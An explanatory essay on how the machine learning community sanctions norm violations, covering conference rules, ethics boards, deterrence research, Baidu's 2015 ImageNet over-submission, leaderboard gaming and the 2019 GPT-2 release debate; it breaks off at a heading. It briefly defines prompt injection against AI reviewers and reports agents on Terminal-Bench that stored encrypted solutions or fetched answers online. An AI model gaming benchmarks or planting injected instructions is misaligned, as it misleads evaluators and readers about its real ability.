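# How the machine learning community punishes researchers who break its norms

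## Who can punish a machine learning researcher, and how

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn from data, such as chatbots, translation software and image generators. Its researchers work in universities and companies, and some work alone on rented computers. They don't need a licence, so nobody can punish them by taking one away, as can happen to a doctor who harms patients. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) observe in *ESR*, a paper on ethics review at Stanford University, that computing also lacks the professional review processes that apply widely in law and medicine.

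A *sanction* is a penalty for breaking a norm. A *formal sanction* comes from a body with stated authority, as when a conference rejects a paper, a website suspends an account or an employer dismisses someone. An *informal sanction* follows no official procedure, such as colleagues signing an open letter, criticising a person in public or quietly no longer inviting them. In a *pile-on*, a very large number of people criticise one person on social media within a short time.

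### How the field publishes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, while researchers in most other sciences publish in journals. The best known conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit papers without their names on them. About three reviewers, whose names the authors do not learn, read and score each paper. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher who handles a batch of papers, weighs the reviews. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2025.

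Conferences have power over researchers because acceptances matter to their careers. When ICLR explained its submission policies for 2027, it said one purpose of peer review was to help institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power.

NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). The paper estimates that a proper review takes two hours and that each submission uses about six hours of expert time. To find enough reviewers, conferences now use *reciprocal reviewers*, authors who must review other people's papers in exchange for a review of their own. This also lets organisers punish careless reviewers by acting against their own submissions. About a fifth of the submissions to ICLR in 2026 had no author who was reviewing. The organisers gave a quarter of those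 a *desk rejection*, meaning that they turned the paper down without a decision on its scientific merit. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

A paper can reach readers without any of this. Researchers can post a preprint, a paper shared before peer review or instead of it, on arXiv, a free server. Its moderators check that a submission belongs there, but they do not referee it. Programmers put code on GitHub. Trained models and datasets go on a *model host*, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download them. Opening an account on GitHub or Hugging Face takes a few minutes.

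A university researcher's supervisor, and sometimes a funder or ethics board, can stop a project before its release. An independent researcher needs nobody's approval, and the first outsiders with any power over the project are usually the staff of the website that hosts it, who learn of the work after it is public. Conferences treat unaffiliated researchers slightly differently. NeurIPS runs its reviewing through a website called OpenReview, whose moderators can take up to two weeks to approve a new profile that has no institutional email address. This is only an identity check, and it affects only people who want to submit.

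### Four kinds of violation

The conduct that draws sanctions falls into four groups.

- Cheating on results: a researcher invents data, or tests a system against a contest's hidden answers more often than the rules allow.
- Abusing peer review: ICML's rejection of 497 papers over AI-written reviews in 2026, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, announced, is the largest example here.
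- Harming outsiders: in 2022 researchers signed a statement condemning GPT-4chan, a language model that its maker had trained on posts from an abusive message board.
- Misconduct towards colleagues: a researcher harasses a co-worker or damages their experiments.

Different violations hurt different people, which affects who is likely to notice. Rivals have a strong reason to check a suspicious score, and conference organisers notice bad reviews because authors complain. People whose photographs or posts end up in a dataset may never hear of it, and if they do, they have no standing in the field.

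### The gatekeepers and their penalties

A *gatekeeper* is a body that controls something the researcher needs. Each can withhold only what it controls.

| Gatekeeper | What it controls | Penalties it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Conference | Publication and a role in reviewing | Reject one or all of an author's papers, remove a reviewer, revoke a publication, bar future submissions |
| Preprint server | Quick public posting | Refuse or remove a paper, suspend the right to post |
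| Model or code host | Storage and downloads | Restrict access, delete files, close an account |
| Contest organiser | Rankings | Strike out results, exclude a team |
| Employer or university | Salary, computers, a degree | Reprimand, withdraw access, dismiss or expel |
| Funder | Money | Refuse, delay or end a grant |

Colleagues and the public control none of these things directly. They can shame someone, or press a gatekeeper to act.

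Conferences have the most detailed written rules. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, for example, forbids collusion, fake identities, fabricated data, attempts to unmask reviewers, and prompt injection. Prompt injection here means planting text in a paper to steer any AI system that reads it, for instance towards a favourable review. The year's program chairs, an integrity chair or an oversight committee investigates suspected breaches. If a paper runs over the page limit or reveals its authors' names, the organisers may reject that paper. If an author colludes, neglects reviewing duties or uses prompt injection, they may reject every paper that author has submitted. For prompt injection, this applies even if some co-authors didn't know about it. ICML also keeps a list of people who broke the rules and may share it with conferences, journals and other organisations that ask for it.

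A penalty can affect researchers who did nothing wrong. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the program chairs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) warn heads of research groups that one abusive paper with their name on it could get all their submissions rejected, whether or not they knew of the abuse. The chairs reason that group leaders will check more carefully if they stand to lose papers. They are probably right, but some blameless students who co-authored those submissions would lose papers too.

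Under its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) may also tell a colluder's home institution, share names with sister conferences, and revoke the publication of a paper that breached its Code of Ethics, even after the conference is over. People whom the chairs accuse of collusion can respond before the chairs make a final decision. ICLR (2025) warned reviewers that they could lose their own submissions if they posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references.

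An average author who gets one desk rejection at NeurIPS loses roughly a one-in-four chance of acceptance, plus the months until the next conference. About three-quarters of submissions are rejected anyway, and luck plays a large part in which ones get in. When NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the second rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Losing ten papers at once, or having an employer find out, is more serious. These penalties don't affect someone who has no employer and doesn't want to publish at conferences.

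### Why ethics boards miss most of the work

Universities also have ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. These boards review research before it starts and can forbid it, which no conference can do. But their rules were written in response to medical abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study and protect the people a researcher studies.

The main American rules are the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Four provisions of the Common Rule can limit how far it applies to a typical machine learning project. It covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so privately funded work may fall outside it. The research must also involve a "human subject", a living person about whom the researcher gathers information by intervening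 or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the researcher handles. Downloading a million forum posts involves no interaction, and a post on an open forum is hardly private. Even if the information counts as private, secondary research on it is exempt when it is publicly available. Finally, HHS tells review boards not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research.

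An ethics review board can ask whether the people who labelled a dataset gave consent, and approve the project without considering how the finished model might affect everyone else. Boards seem to work this way in practice. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's do not count a project as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, reports that boards typically see machine learning projects that involve annotators or experimental subjects, and that hardly anyone reviews the wider social effects.

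Review boards can also lack expertise or be unavailable. Computer security researchers interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) described boards that could not judge technical study designs, and one researcher had no board and could not afford an outside one. If a study involves human participants and no formal review process exists, NeurIPS lets authors use an informal one, such as a review by their peers.

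Some institutions have set up broader ethics review. Microsoft Research started an ethics review programme in 2013 and Google DeepMind a review committee in 2019, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023). Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* policy now requires board review of any research that uses AI, with or without human subjects, though the university expects that most projects may qualify for exemption.

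Stanford's scheme is the most instructive of these because it works by withholding funding. Applicants to a large AI funding programme must describe the risks their project poses to society and discuss them with a panel from several disciplines, and the programme releases no money until they finish. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey told Bernstein and colleagues that the process had influenced their project's design. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because those researchers had just needed the panel's co-operation to get their grants. All of them were also willing to go through the process again, which is harder to attribute to that pressure. The scheme has no power over researchers who don't need a grant.

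### What it means for a sanction to work

People who argue about whether a sanction "worked" often mean different things. *Specific deterrence* means that the sanctioned person does not repeat the conduct. *General deterrence* means that other people refrain because they saw the sanction or know of the rule. *Containment* means that the harmful model, dataset or paper becomes unavailable. A sanction can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a host can delete a file without changing its author's mind, and an author who regrets releasing a model can withdraw it after strangers have already copied it.

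A punishment can have four separate effects. The person may comply with what others demanded, they may stop breaking the norm for good, other people may stop breaking it, and the rules may change.

Compliance and new rules leave public traces, such as a missing file or an extra paragraph in a call for papers. Deterrence is much harder to establish, because nobody records the papers that researchers decided not to write. If nobody repeats an offence for five years, the sanction may have deterred people, or hardly anyone may have wanted to commit the offence in the first place.

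### Two findings from outside the field

Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the research on crime, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Lee and McCrary found that offending in Florida barely drops when people turn eighteen, even though they then face much harsher courts. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from a scheme in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened felons with far longer sentences for gun crimes. By contrast, a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Severity does have some effect, though. Helland and Tabarrok found about 20% fewer arrests among Californians who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offence, but they estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more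 than the crime it prevented.

Suppose one conference catches half of its cheats and rejects one paper from each, while another catches one cheat in a hundred and rejects fifty papers from each. Cheats lose half a paper on average at both. Nagin's evidence suggests that the conference that catches half will see less cheating. It also suggests that punishment will do little to deter fabrication, since a reviewer with two hours for a paper has little hope of spotting invented results.

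Nagin adds two qualifications that also apply to researchers. Certain punishment deters only if it hurts at least somewhat, and much of the hurt may be informal, such as censure from friends and family and lost standing, which can begin with the arrest itself. Informal punishment may matter even more to researchers because they depend on their reputations, although this is a guess based on research about criminals. Nagin also doubts that punishment deters the person punished, since prison seems to leave reoffending unchanged or slightly worse than milder penalties do.

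Some groups also police themselves. In a chapter of the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports that some users of shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems write their own rules, watch one another and punish rule-breakers, even when they lose something by doing so. A few of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. Ostrom collected cases in which people sharing a resource had not ruined it, although the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that they would unless someone outside imposed a solution.

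Ostrom drew eight principles from the institutions that lasted, and listed them in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*. They include monitors who answer to the resource's users or are users themselves, quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and *graduated sanctions*, penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) covered 91 studies and found good empirical support for the principles.

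Reviewers' time is a similar shared resource. An author who floods a conference with weak papers, or who skimps on reviewing, leaves less for everyone else. Most reviewers are also authors, so the people who monitor the resource also use it. Some penalties are graduated too. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which area chairs who fall behind cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they catch up, with desk rejection and future bans still available as heavier penalties. ICML's rule on prompt injection fits Ostrom's principle less well, because a co-author who knew nothing about the injection can be punished as heavily as the one who did it.

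The comparison is weakest for harm to outsiders. Fishers go hungry if their bay is emptied, so they have a reason to punish anyone who overfishes. Researchers who release a harmful model may never meet anyone it hurts, and neither may the colleagues who could object. Ostrom's list also begins with a clear boundary around who may use the resource, which a site where anyone can open an account lacks.

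## Baidu's extra submissions to the ImageNet contest, 2015

In 2015 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, tested an image recognition system against the ImageNet contest's hidden answers about four times as often as the rules allowed. The organisers publicly named the company, Baidu fired the team's leader, and MIT Technology Review called the affair machine learning's "first cheating scandal".

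### The contest and its limit

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest that began in 2010. In its best-known task, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories such as "red fox" and "water bottle". Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The organisers released 100,000 test photographs but kept the labels secret. Contestants uploaded their programs' guesses to a server, which returned a score. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

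*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that the best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. A person who tried the task had an error of 5.1%. In February 2015 Microsoft reported 4.94% and Google 4.82%, and on 11 May Baidu reported 4.58%. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015), which announced Baidu's result, credited it to larger networks, a huge number of altered copies of the training photographs, and a purpose-built supercomputer with 144 graphics processors.

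Contestants could check their progress on the server between the yearly contests, but the upload page included the rule "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". ImageNet (2015) quoted this line in a notice to contestants that May.

### Why many tries inflate a score

Suppose a student answers 100 true-or-false questions by tossing a coin. The average mark is 50, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5. If the student guesses this way on 200 attempts and reports only the best mark, that mark will be about 64, even though the student knows none of the answers.

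Luck matters much less on a test of 100,000 photographs than on a small one. If a program's true error rate is 4.8%, the standard deviation of its measured error is the square root of 0.048 × 0.952 / 100,000, or about 0.07 percentage points. Among 200 equally good programs whose scores vary independently, the best would have a measured error of about 4.61%, which is about 2.75 standard deviations, or 0.19 points, below the true rate. In this simple case, picking the luckiest of 200 tries produces about three-quarters of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google without any improvement in the program.

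The effect of luck was probably smaller. Successive versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so chance affects their scores in mostly the same way. If the versions shared three-quarters of the variance, the gain from luck would halve to about 0.09 points. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues proved that similarity between programs limits the damage from reusing a test, and suggested this as one reason popular tests had stayed useful through years of heavy use. Many of Baidu's early attempts were also too weak to compete for the top score.

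A team can also use the scores to decide which methods to develop further, which fits each new version more closely to the test photographs. In theory, this can inflate a score more than luck does. On a problem with two categories, a contestant who exploits the scores as effectively as possible can gain an advantage proportional to the square root of *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test examples. For 200 submissions and 100,000 photographs, that square root is about 4.5 percentage points. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the maximum advantage is much smaller when there are many categories. With 1,000 categories, their formula gives about 0.2 points, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Both figures describe a deliberate attack on the test, and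 there is no sign that Baidu's engineers attempted anything so elaborate.

Baidu's error fell by 1.4 points from its earlier result of 5.98%, a drop of about twenty standard deviations. Luck can explain at most a small part of that, and most of the engineering progress was probably real. But the claim to have beaten Google rested on the last quarter of a point, which is about the size of the uncertainty in a single score. Russakovsky and colleagues gave the 2014 winner's error of 6.66% a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%.

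### What the organisers found

The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, three days after Baidu announced its record, and told the Baidu researchers on 17 May. Two days later they told all contestants that one group had used several accounts to get round the limit, but they did not name Baidu until 2 June.

In that second notice, ImageNet (2015) reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. Two submissions a week would have totalled 48 over those 24 weeks. The team made more than 40 submissions in the five days from 15 to 19 March. The blogger dswalter, in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, read the organisers' graphs as showing that Baidu had submitted more often than all other teams combined. The submissions clustered just before the record score, which dswalter interpreted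 as fine-tuning on the test itself.

For two months, nobody acted on Baidu's burst of submissions in March. Baidu's record then drew attention to its entries. A team that made the same 200 submissions but finished tenth might well have escaped notice.

On 22 May the organisers told the authors that their results were not directly comparable with other teams' and that any new Baidu entry building on them would raise concern. The organisers therefore "requested that they refrain" from using the server or entering the contest for 12 months. Newspapers reported this request as a year-long ban. Baidu could hardly refuse it, since the organisers ran the server and could ignore its entries. The wording left it unclear whether Baidu's other image recognition researchers, who had done nothing wrong, could still take part.

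### The dismissal and the denial

The team leader, Ren Wu, apologised in a message that the organisers published with their notice of 2 June. He called the extra submissions a mistake and said the team had added a note to its paper. According to dswalter, the team later replaced the paper on arXiv with a version that was no longer available.

Chen's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* reported that Baidu at first spoke of an "honest mistake". On 11 June, four weeks after the organisers noticed the problem, Baidu announced that it had dismissed a team leader who had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. It did not name the person, but VentureBeat confirmed that it was Wu.

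Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's research, gave more detail in a letter to staff, a copy of which appeared on a web forum. The four junior engineers kept their jobs under a new manager. Some of them had heard rumours that other organisations also held several ImageNet accounts and assumed this was acceptable. The engineers built computer systems and knew little about image recognition, so they didn't understand why repeated testing mattered. Ng conceded that there was "some ambiguity" about how the rule applied, but argued that engineers who don't understand a rule can ask about it. He set up a panel of senior scientists whom they could consult in confidence. He also warned that engineers who took part in a breach without raising a concern could be dismissed, even if they were following a supervisor's orders.

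Wu rejected the accusation. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* quotes an email in which he argued that the limit applied to each person. The paper had five authors, so by his count the team could have submitted about 260 times. He admitted that the team had twice submitted more than ten times in a week, and said he had apologised for this at his managers' request.

The upload page did use the word "you", and Wu's arithmetic is roughly right. But five people with two submissions each would have needed only five accounts, and the organisers counted at least 30. dswalter also objected that a limit per person would reward whoever could recruit the most co-authors.

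It's still hard to say how much of this was deliberate. In an update to *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence found Wu's explanation "quite plausible". He distinguished looking at the test too often for extra information from doing so to game the contest. He pointed out that the organisers had a full record of the submissions, which might settle the question, and said Baidu should publish anything more that its inquiry had found. In an earlier post, *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), Lawrence blamed the research community for attaching so much importance to one set of pictures. He also warned against a "witchhunt", because some online comments about the Chinese team were openly racist.

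Baidu's penalty was much harsher than the organisers', although the company probably would not have acted without their public notice. The penalty did not end Wu's career. He founded NovuMind in 2015, and *Ex-Baidu Scientist Blazes AI Shortcut* (Yoshida, 2017) reported that two years later the company had 50 staff and was developing a chip for running neural networks. He had left the kind of work in which he could repeat the offence, so his later conduct is weak evidence of whether the penalty deterred him. As far as the public record shows, Baidu complied. It accepted that its team had broken the rules, dropped the disputed result and introduced training on research integrity.

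### Whether the field stopped doing it

The affair doesn't seem to have made other researchers use their test sets more sparingly. Four years later, Mania and colleagues described excessive reuse of test data as commonplace. Most of this reuse broke no rule, because most tests are published with their answers and nobody counts attempts. It also seems to have done less harm than it could have in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the public rankings from over a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, which entrants could consult throughout, with final rankings on data that the organisers used only once. It found little evidence that the public scores were seriously inflated.

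The incentive to inflate scores grew after chatbots became commercial products. In Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, visitors choose the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same question. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena's operators let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. This is the same selection effect as in the Baidu case, except that the organisers permitted it.

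Singh and colleagues measured the effect by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model finished 38 points apart, with nine models in between. These trials are better evidence than the paper's simulation, for which the paper gives conflicting results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, as the paper acknowledges. Chatbot Arena's operators called the paper's framing misleading and said they publish a score only for the model that a company releases.

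Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one the public could download. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid this. The operators said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the difference clearer. They tightened their policy and ranked the public version too, but announced no penalty. Meta's own reaction may have been harsher. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun had almost nothing to do with the project, and Zuckerberg may have had other reasons to be unhappy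 with it.

Clearer cases of cheating came from Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In September 2025 a company called OpenBlock Labs claimed first place after giving its agent, OB-1, more time than the rules allowed. The organisers accepted that the company had acted in good faith and clarified their instructions (Terminal-Bench, 2025), and the company soon submitted a new entry. In March 2026 OB-1 was in first place on a newer version of the test. A developer of a rival agent, writing as Monk Z (2026), unpacked OB-1's software and published the findings in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*. The organisers responded with *Leaderboard integrity update*, which lists that case with two others.

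| Entrant | What the organisers reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBlock's OB-1 | Encrypted solutions stored inside the agent | Removed the entry; the company apologised publicly |
| QuantFlow's Pilot | The test files uploaded with the agent, by accident according to the company | Removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | An agent that fetched solutions from the internet | Rescored the affected attempts to zero |

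Storing the answers inside the program is a more obvious violation than submitting too often, yet OpenBlock lost only its place in the ranking and some reputation. Terminal-Bench decides case by case whether a company that cheated may enter again. In these later cases, no organiser asked a company to stay away for a year, and no employer is publicly known to have dismissed a named person for cheating. Companies now enter far more tests than in 2015, with far more money at stake, and no one counts breaches, so it is impossible to tell from these cases whether the rate of misuse rose or fell. They do make it hard to believe that Wu's dismissal had a lasting deterrent effect on others. NIST, the American standards agency, has warned that cheating on tests of AI agents is already a challenge for evaluators.

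Some inflated scores have no obvious culprit. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, in February 2026, eighteen months after releasing it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) treats the retirement as the most visible sign of old problems, including wrong answer keys and test material that had leaked into companies' training data. Such leaks can be accidental. Ganhotra proposes publishing every ranking with an audit trail that includes checks for leaks and a second score on cleaner questions.

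Terminal-Bench now requires a full log of every successful attempt and uses an AI judge to check the logs. Entrants can challenge the judge's findings. If the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, as Nagin's review of crime research suggests, routine checks like these should prevent more cheating than another dismissal would.

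## The student who withheld a copy of GPT-2, 2019

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2, a text-generating program. Its maker, the American company OpenAI, had released only a reduced version because it feared misuse. Leahy asked the public for reasons not to go ahead. Less than a week later he decided to keep his copy private, although nobody had punished him and few people had the power to.

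### Why OpenAI held the model back

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more, but even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, listed misuses that worried the company, such as misleading news stories, impersonation and bulk spam. OpenAI therefore withheld its training data, its training code and the largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a program adjusts as it learns). It released a version with 124 million parameters, a figure it first gave as 117 million.

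OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many had a copy at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse in between. It also shared the biggest models with selected outside researchers.

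### The case for publishing, and the reply

Machine learning researchers usually publish their trained models, so many of them saw OpenAI as the one breaking a norm. Some accused it of a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The accusation was a mild, informal sanction for OpenAI's caution.

Hugh Zhang argued for releasing GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). Zhang wrote that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. In Zhang's example, Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang also found GPT-2's samples too incoherent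 for propaganda and feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that pictures mostly illustrate claims people make in words. A program that writes endless varied comments could fake public support for any cause. Knowing that such fakes are possible doesn't help a reader tell which comments are real, so this seems a good answer to the Photoshop comparison. But Zelikman also expected someone to publish a copy within months.

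Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained its predecessor on eight graphics processors in a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times bigger. Renting eighty processors for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard was undecided about withholding the model, because it would give people a couple of months to prepare but leave the defenders worse equipped.

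### How Leahy changed his mind

Leahy studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. Google supplied the computing, which was the expensive part, through a free programme for researchers. He set a release date of 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

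He defended the plan in an essay of about 11,000 words, arguing partly that the release would push people to deal with online misinformation, and promised to read every reply. The usual gatekeepers had little power over him because he had done the work in his free time, had already finished training the model, and didn't need a conference to publish it.

Staff at OpenAI talked to Leahy for about an hour, but he still planned to go ahead. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, then talked to him and changed his mind. Some readers thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline, but Shlegeris said afterwards that he would not have got in touch without the public announcement.

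In his essay "The Hacker Learns to Trust", Leahy argued that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI system and that researchers need shared safety habits before then. He still did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous. Careers and profits depend on publishing first, so researchers already have a reason not to pause. He warned that if colleagues also ridicule those who pause, or publish the withheld work themselves, laboratories will keep lowering their safety standards to compete. He therefore wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. He called his decision mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith.

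If outsiders defer to every safety concern, a company can protect a commercial advantage by calling its product dangerous, and only rich organisations will have the best models. Leahy's rule works only if companies raise such concerns honestly, or if someone independent can check them.

### The copy was much weaker than GPT-2

With OpenAI's help, Leahy compared the two models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean probability the model gives to the actual next word, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10. The records in this table come from OpenAI's announcement, and the other scores come from Leahy.

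| Test | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 99 | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On all three tests, the copy scored worse than the records GPT-2 had broken. In his *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that his earlier evaluation had been careless. He had let training text leak into the test data and used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. He doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

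The student thought he knew how to fix his copy of GPT-2, but he stopped working on it. He kept the file private partly because someone could have used it as a head start on a stronger model, and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message.

### Two students who published

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released a full-size copy called OpenGPT-2. They, too, had never worked on language models and used free computing from Google. They adapted the code of Grover, a system other researchers had built to write and detect fake news. Their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, as Howard had predicted in February.

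In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that if two newcomers could replicate GPT-2, many others could too, so OpenAI's delay in releasing the model offered little protection. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, and that publishing one would therefore help defenders.

OpenAI came to accept part of this. On 5 November 2019 it released the full GPT-2, partly to make its output easier to detect, along with a detector that caught about 95% of it. But such a detector is of limited use. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the posts it flagged. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy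 of at least 99.9%. It also conceded that publishing the detector would help people evade it. Release probably helped researchers study detection, but the tools they had in 2019 could not have protected a website.

There is no sign that any gatekeeper penalised the Brown students. In OpenAI's report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) thanked Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy alike for their comments.

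### Did persuasion work?

Leahy dropped his public plan before his own deadline and credited the people who had argued with him. Some readers suggested instead that he was responding to attention from prestigious people and had little to lose because his copy was poor. But he had already turned down OpenAI's staff, the most prestigious people involved. He said that discovering how weak the copy was had tempted him to publish it, because a weak model posed little threat.

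Respectful treatment probably made him easier to persuade. He had expected people to ignore or antagonise him. One reader guessed that he would have published out of spite if people had made the same arguments insultingly, although another pointed out that he had given serious answers to plenty of sneering comments.

He also withheld only his largest model. He had already published his training code, instructions for collecting the data, and two smaller models, one of them slightly bigger than anything OpenAI had released by then. Shlegeris and others had talked him out of one release without turning him against open models in general. In 2020 he helped to found EleutherAI, which Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective that works to open-source AI research. EleutherAI later published models larger than GPT-2, and the maker of GPT-4chan built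 on one of them. Leahy later started Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety.

### Did it make any difference?

Leahy's decision had almost no direct effect. If he had published on 1 July, a bad full-size copy would have been available about seven weeks before OpenGPT-2 appeared. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large.

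One person's restraint achieves little when many others can do the same work. Suppose that twenty groups can copy a model and that each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its copy private. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Persuading one group to hold back for certain raises that chance only to 13.5%. The group most willing to publish effectively decides for all of them, a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*.

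Leahy hoped for a norm that other groups would share. By the same calculation, if such a norm raised each group's probability of not publishing from 90% to 99%, the chance that nobody publishes would rise from 12% to 82%. A symbolic act could matter a great deal if it influenced the other groups, but there is little evidence that his did. Hugging Face and the Grover team had held back their larger models before he announced his decision, and Gokaslan and Cohen published two months after it.

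For about six months, nobody released a full-size GPT-2. OpenAI took this as evidence that laboratories can coordinate, but some may have kept their models private for commercial reasons or because they didn't want to publish. After the Brown students released theirs, keeping the other models private protected very little.

The delay may not have protected much anyway. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers found the full model's text barely more credible, at 6.91 out of 10, than that of the 774-million-parameter version OpenAI had released in August, at 6.72. Solaiman and colleagues had mostly monitored public forums and acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. They found people discussing misuse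 after the February announcement, apparently because of the press coverage, but less so by May.

### How people have judged the decision since

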